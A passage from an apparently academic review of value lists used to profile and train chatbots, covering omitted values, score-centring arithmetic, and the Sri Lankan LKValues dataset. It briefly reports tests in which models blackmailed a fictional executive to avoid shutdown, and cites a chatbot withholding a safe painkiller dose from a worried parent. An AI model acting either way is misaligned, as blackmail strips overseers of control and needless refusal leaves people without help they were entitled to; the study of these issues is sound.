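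Arora and colleagues argue more broadly against using Schwartz's list for chatbots, because it presumes a respondent with agency and coherent preferences and because its values are hard to interpret and to express in conversation. Their replacement list of 15 values also has gaps. They chose the values only from the social, protective and personal groups of the Claude taxonomy, excluding the practical and epistemic groups, which account for more than half of all the labels in that study. They also required each value to appear in exactly one of two competing replies. This rule is sensible for building training data, but it tends to remove values that nearly every reply expresses.

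### Harm, oversight and self-preservation

Schwartz's value of conformity combines avoiding harm with following convention. A model can easily do one without the other, for example by refusing to help with a legal and socially accepted practice on the grounds that someone will get hurt.

Benevolence can't stand in for harm prevention, because helping and not harming can conflict. The philosopher W. D. Ross listed them as separate duties in 1930, and Ashkinaze and colleagues took both from him, under the names beneficence and non-maleficence. A chatbot that withholds the maximum safe dose of a painkiller from a worried parent may avoid one risk but leave the parent without help, so it should score higher on non-maleficence and lower on beneficence. In the Claude study, the model strongly resisted a user's values in only 3.0% of conversations, but harm prevention was typical of those conversations.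 A list without harm prevention would therefore miss what the model expresses when the stakes are highest.

Accepting human oversight is harder to find on any list. Claude's constitution gives high priority to not undermining people's ability to correct or stop an AI system, while leaving the model free to object openly. An agent that carries out every instruction, including harmful ones, would probably score higher on conformity portraits than one that refuses harmful instructions but never interferes when its operators want to retrain it or shut it down. A developer who cares about oversight wants the second agent.

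Lists drawn from conversations are unlikely to fill this gap. The Claude study did find "human agency", but mainly in discussions of technology ethics, where the model gives an opinion about people and machines in general. Ordinary users hardly ever give a chatbot a chance to resist a shutdown. Researchers won't see a value in conversations that never call for it, however many they collect, so they have to create situations that do.

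Self-preservation has the same difficulty, and it is also grouped with other kinds of safety under a single value. Schwartz's security covers the safety of society, of relationships and of oneself. Ashkinaze and colleagues shortened it to "An Agent should be safe and secure", which could describe an agent that is harmless to others or one that is well protected. In Lee's study, six of the eight models chose security in 95.1% to 99.8% of the defense-dilemma pairings that included it. Nearly all of these pairings presumably concerned the safety of people and countries, but the study's definition of security also included the self, and the percentages don't separate the two.

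Merging personal safety and social stability into one value does limited damage when the inventory is used on people, since those who worry about their own safety often want a stable society too. The damage could be serious for AI agents. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to shut them down. A model that does this and a model that recommends smoke alarms could both score high on security. Separate items about continuing to run, keeping one's current goals and protecting other people would be easy to write.

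### Animals, future generations and religion

Schwartz's nineteen-value list has a separate score for nature, but caring for nature is not the same as caring about animals. A conservationist may support shooting deer to save a forest, and someone concerned about animal suffering may object, yet both could rate a portrait about protecting nature very highly. The version of universalism adapted by Ashkinaze and colleagues mentions the welfare of everyone beyond the end-users but leaves out nature. Ross wrote of "other beings" whose condition we can improve, which could include animals, but their version of the duty he described is to maximize aggregate good, without specifying whose.

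Nearly every list in this field omits future generations. Long-term orientation concerns thrift and perseverance, and a family can save for its own children without considering people born in two hundred years. Sustainability is closer to concern for future generations, but only some lists include it. The case for adding animals and future people rests mostly on argument so far. No study has shown that models differ much on either once researchers account for the models' general concern for others, though this would be easy to test.

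The evidence on religion is better. Schwartz places religious devotion under tradition, so a person who observes inherited rituals scores high on it, while one who left the family's church to seek meaning through meditation may score low. Cheng and Fleischmann's merged list includes spirituality, whose importance varies between communities. In Re³Culture, participants from Singapore chose questions about religion and spirituality more often than the average of the four groups, by 2.07 percentage points. The gap is small, but large for a topic that few participants chose.

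For a chatbot, religion matters more as a subject of advice than as a personal goal. For example, a user may ask whether to follow a parent's wishes about a religious wedding, which involves tradition, autonomy, family and faith. A profile that includes only some of these values will attribute the model's answer to the ones it includes.

### Local values

In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) built a list of values for a single country, Sri Lanka. They took candidates from the World Values Survey, Hofstede's questionnaire and the Political Compass, an online political test. They suspected that these sources would miss local values, so they also asked seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Kimi, for values associated with Sri Lankan society. Fifteen of the suggestions were new. The researchers then asked 205 people about 51 candidates, in Sinhala, Tamil and English,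 and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed.

They don't identify the fifteen in their results, but exactly fifteen values have 192 or 193 answers, which suggests these are the ones. They include respect for elders (endorsed by 97.4%), hospitality (93.8%), gratitude (92.2%) and shamefulness (87.6%). All fifteen passed, which could be taken as evidence that the global surveys had left out much of what Sri Lankans care about most.

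The values that failed make this doubtful. Democracy received 10.7%, opposition to corruption 7.9% and peace 31.6%, in a country whose civil war ended only in 2009. Muthugala and colleagues warn that these figures may reflect the questions rather than the importance of the values. In their pilot, many people rated "political freedom" as unimportant when asked about it by name but supported it in a scenario. The fifteen additions all had scenarios. The survey may therefore have compared two ways of asking as much as two sets of values, and the researchers may have added some missing values while leaving out others that people also consider important.

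The cutoff is unreliable for other values too. Spirituality passed with 55.6%, plus or minus 5.0 points at 85% confidence. At the more usual 95%, the margin would be about 6.8 points, which puts the lower end below half. Equality passed with 52.5% and community failed with 46.9%, but the sample is too small to reliably place them on opposite sides of the cutoff. The respondents were also volunteers who answered online.

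The Sri Lankan list includes happiness and spirituality, both of which Schwartz left out. The two decisions are compatible, because Schwartz wanted values that distinguish people and Muthugala and colleagues wanted values that most people share. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. This is 0.025 for respect for elders and 0.245 for political freedom, which 43.1% endorsed. The survey kept the value on which Sri Lankans differed least and discarded one with about ten times the variance. A list made this way may be a reasonable statement of common ground, but it would describe disagreement poorly.

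### How an omitted value disappears

Omissions seldom leave blanks in the data, because a classifier usually moves the missing value into another category.

Yao and colleagues wanted to know whether people's questionnaire answers predict the values they apply to a concrete question. The questionnaire scores Schwartz's ten values, but participants had ranked specific principles, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 match each principle to exactly one of the ten values. They told it to choose the closest if several seemed related and gave it no way to answer "none". It therefore had to assign both "basing decisions on solid evidence" and "showing sincere gratitude and appreciation" to values on Schwartz's list, such as self-direction, universalism or security.

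After this translation, the questionnaires put pairs of values in the right order 53% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Yao and colleagues conclude that abstract profiles only weakly recover priorities in real situations. That may well be true, but forced labels would produce the same symptom. Suppose the questionnaire gets 56% of pairs right when both principles have a proper Schwartz category. If half of all pairs include a principle that doesn't, and the questionnaire can only guess at those, the overall figure is

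0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.53

Nobody knows the real proportions. Repeating the analysis with a "none of these" option would help estimate them, and the share of principles in that category would directly measure how much the list leaves out. More than one classifier should be used, since GPT-4o and Gemini disagreed widely in *Lessons Without Borders?* about how often no Schwartz value applied.

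Participants could add a value when the menu lacked the one they wanted. But when the researchers compared communities, they replaced any label that didn't match one of the 396 principles with the nearest principle, so the comparison could lose values that participants had added. The researchers kept the original labels, so others can still count the new values.

Values are also lost before any data exist. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether models can tell what a user cares about. A model sees up to 40 past choices in which the user always prefers, for example, an agent that avoids harm and adapts its behavior over one that corrects past errors and behaves the same way every time. The pairing then changes, and the model has to predict whether the user will choose by the value (avoiding harm) or the surface feature (adapting behavior). Nine models, all old by now, predicted the choice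 that matched the value only 30% of the time.

The benchmark started from Ross's seven duties and Schwartz's ten values and kept eleven of the seventeen. It omits gratitude because it was unclear what a grateful assistant should do and the trial scenarios were poor. It also omits self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power, which Schwartz classes as personal, because the benchmark was meant to cover values about how others should behave.

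Both decisions are understandable, but each has a drawback. The opening example in Ashkinaze and colleagues' paper is a patient who keeps choosing doctors who explain the options, because the patient values autonomy. In Schwartz's terms that is self-direction, so the benchmark can't test the value in this example. An assistant can also give advice about gratitude without feeling it. A Re³Culture question asks whether to accept exam notes from a classmate who expects a favor in return. One Chinese participant advised caution and listed sincere gratitude as the first reason, and a chatbot could give the same advice and state the same reason.

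The 30% average also depends on which values were included. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42% of the time. If all eleven values had equal weight, removing tradition alone would lower the average to about 28%. Six values are missing, so the average for these eleven can't safely be generalized to human values as a whole.

### What an omission does to the other scores

Leaving out a value also affects the scores of the values that remain. In the earlier example with nine portraits, a respondent's mean rating was 3.89, and achievement had a centred score of +0.44. Suppose the questionnaire had also included three portraits about accuracy, and the respondent had rated each of them 6. The twelve ratings would then add up to 53, and their mean would be 4.42.

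| Value | Mean rating | Centred, without accuracy | Centred, with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.00 | – | +1.58 |
| Benevolence | 5.67 | +1.78 | +1.25 |
| Achievement | 4.33 | +0.44 | −0.08 |
| Power | 1.67 | −2.22 | −2.75 |

Achievement has gone from above average to below it, although the respondent rated it exactly as before. In general, if a list has k values with equal numbers of portraits and an overall mean of M, adding a value with mean rating a lowers every existing centred score by

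(a − M) / (k + 1)

In this example, the shift is (6 − 3.89) / 4 = 0.53. The order of the old values and the distances between them stay the same. On a full list of nineteen values with an overall mean of 4, adding one value rated 6 would shift the others by 0.1, and adding five would shift them by about 0.42.

Comparisons between models are more sensitive to the choice of list. If a second model gives the same nine ratings but rates the accuracy portraits 3, 3 and 3, the two profiles are identical on the short list. On the longer list, the second model's centred achievement score is 0.75 higher, and a reader who looked only at that score might call it the more ambitious model. Neither result is wrong, but papers should report centred scores together with the list used and, ideally, the raw means.

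The averaging rule also affects the results. Yao and colleagues centre on the mean of the ten value scores, while many researchers use the mean of all the portraits. In the 21-portrait questionnaire, universalism has three portraits and the other values have two each. If someone rates universalism 6 and everything else 4, the mean is 4.2 by the first method and 4.29 by the second. Merging or splitting a value can shift the whole profile slightly even when the portraits don't change.

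Forced-choice scores depend on the list in a similar way. Gemma 4 31B chose universalism in 95.1% of its pairings with the nine other values in Lee's study. If the list had also included accuracy, and accuracy had won every time, universalism's win rate would have dropped to 85.6%. The ratios of Bradley-Terry strengths would not change, provided the model's choices fit the formula.

### When a list becomes a training target

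A gap in a description can mislead a reader, but once developers train on the list, it can also change the model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use Schwartz's nineteen values to adapt a chatbot's advice to each user. The user first fills in the 57-portrait questionnaire. When the user asks something, another model rates the relevance r of each value to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by the user's centred score u,

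s = u × r

and steers the reply toward the two values with the highest s. The researchers tried three ways of steering, and the most effective combined a prompt that names the two values with small add-on sets of weights, one trained for each of the nineteen.

If all nineteen relevance ratings are 0, the system treats the question as neutral and does not change the reply. That is probably harmless when a user asks to convert miles to kilometers, but less clearly right when a user asks how much uncertainty to admit in a forecast. The risk is greater when a question involves both a listed value and an unlisted one. Someone who prizes achievement and asks for help with a grant application will get a reply that leans toward achievement, with no accuracy target to counteract it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh check the logical quality of the replies, which should catch muddled reasoning but might miss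 a polished exaggeration.

The shift in centred scores matters here because the prompt also tells the model to give less weight to relevant values with negative scores. In the example with the accuracy portraits, achievement fell from +0.44 to −0.08. A system like this one would therefore promote achievement for the user under the short list and play it down under the longer one, even though the user's answers were the same. With nineteen values, adding one more would change the sign only of scores already close to zero, but every user is likely to have a few of those. The researchers say their method would work with any well-defined list, so a developer could add the missing values before training.

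Muthugala and colleagues have already used the Sri Lankan list to create training data. They had GPT-5-Mini sort about 73,000 news records by the 40 values, one value per record, and turned the 46,717 that matched into about 150,000 training examples. Each example describes a situation and explains how it supports a value. None is labelled peace, democracy or anti-corruption, so a report on a bribery trial may have been filed under justice or accountability, or left out. Because the explanations cover only support, the examples include no cases in which two values conflict.

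Training raised the accuracy of one small Qwen model on the accompanying test from 61.0% to 86.3% but lowered that of an Aya model from 73.4% to 56.9%. The test covers the same 40 values as the training data, so it can't show whether the Qwen model became better or worse at questions about peace or corruption. Its performance on those questions may well have changed, since Arora and colleagues found that training on one value affects others, so developers who train on a list should test on values that aren't on it.

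### Whether any list of words could be enough

Some critics would object that adding items would not fix the lists. Smart and colleagues borrow a distinction from anthropology between thin and thick conceptions of value. A thin conception is an abstraction such as "autonomy", while a thick one includes the purposes and social setting needed to understand people's conduct. On this view, a list of 3,307 thin words has the same defect as a list of nineteen, because both omit how people live by their values, which is what matters about them.

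Some evidence supports the critics. Huang and colleagues found that autonomy meant different things in different conversations: a right in personal matters, a way to get better work out of a team, something with ethical limits in medicine, and a stage of development in teaching. Priorities also change with the subject, so no single ranking fits every topic. When people in Re³Culture answered questions about law and social justice, conformity had a larger share of their value rankings than self-direction (0.201 compared with 0.153). For questions about their own life choices, self-direction had a much larger share than conformity (0.361 compared with 0.115).

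But the researchers could see this reversal only because they used the same two words for both subjects. If they had written a thick description of each case without shared terms, they would have had thousands of stories and no way to detect the reversal. The objection is strong against publishing a profile without its context or training a model on the bare words, but weaker against lists themselves. The Claude study partly answers the objection by making the list longer, dividing autonomy into "patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy". No label can show how a particular model treats a particular patient, so a researcher has to read the replies to find out.
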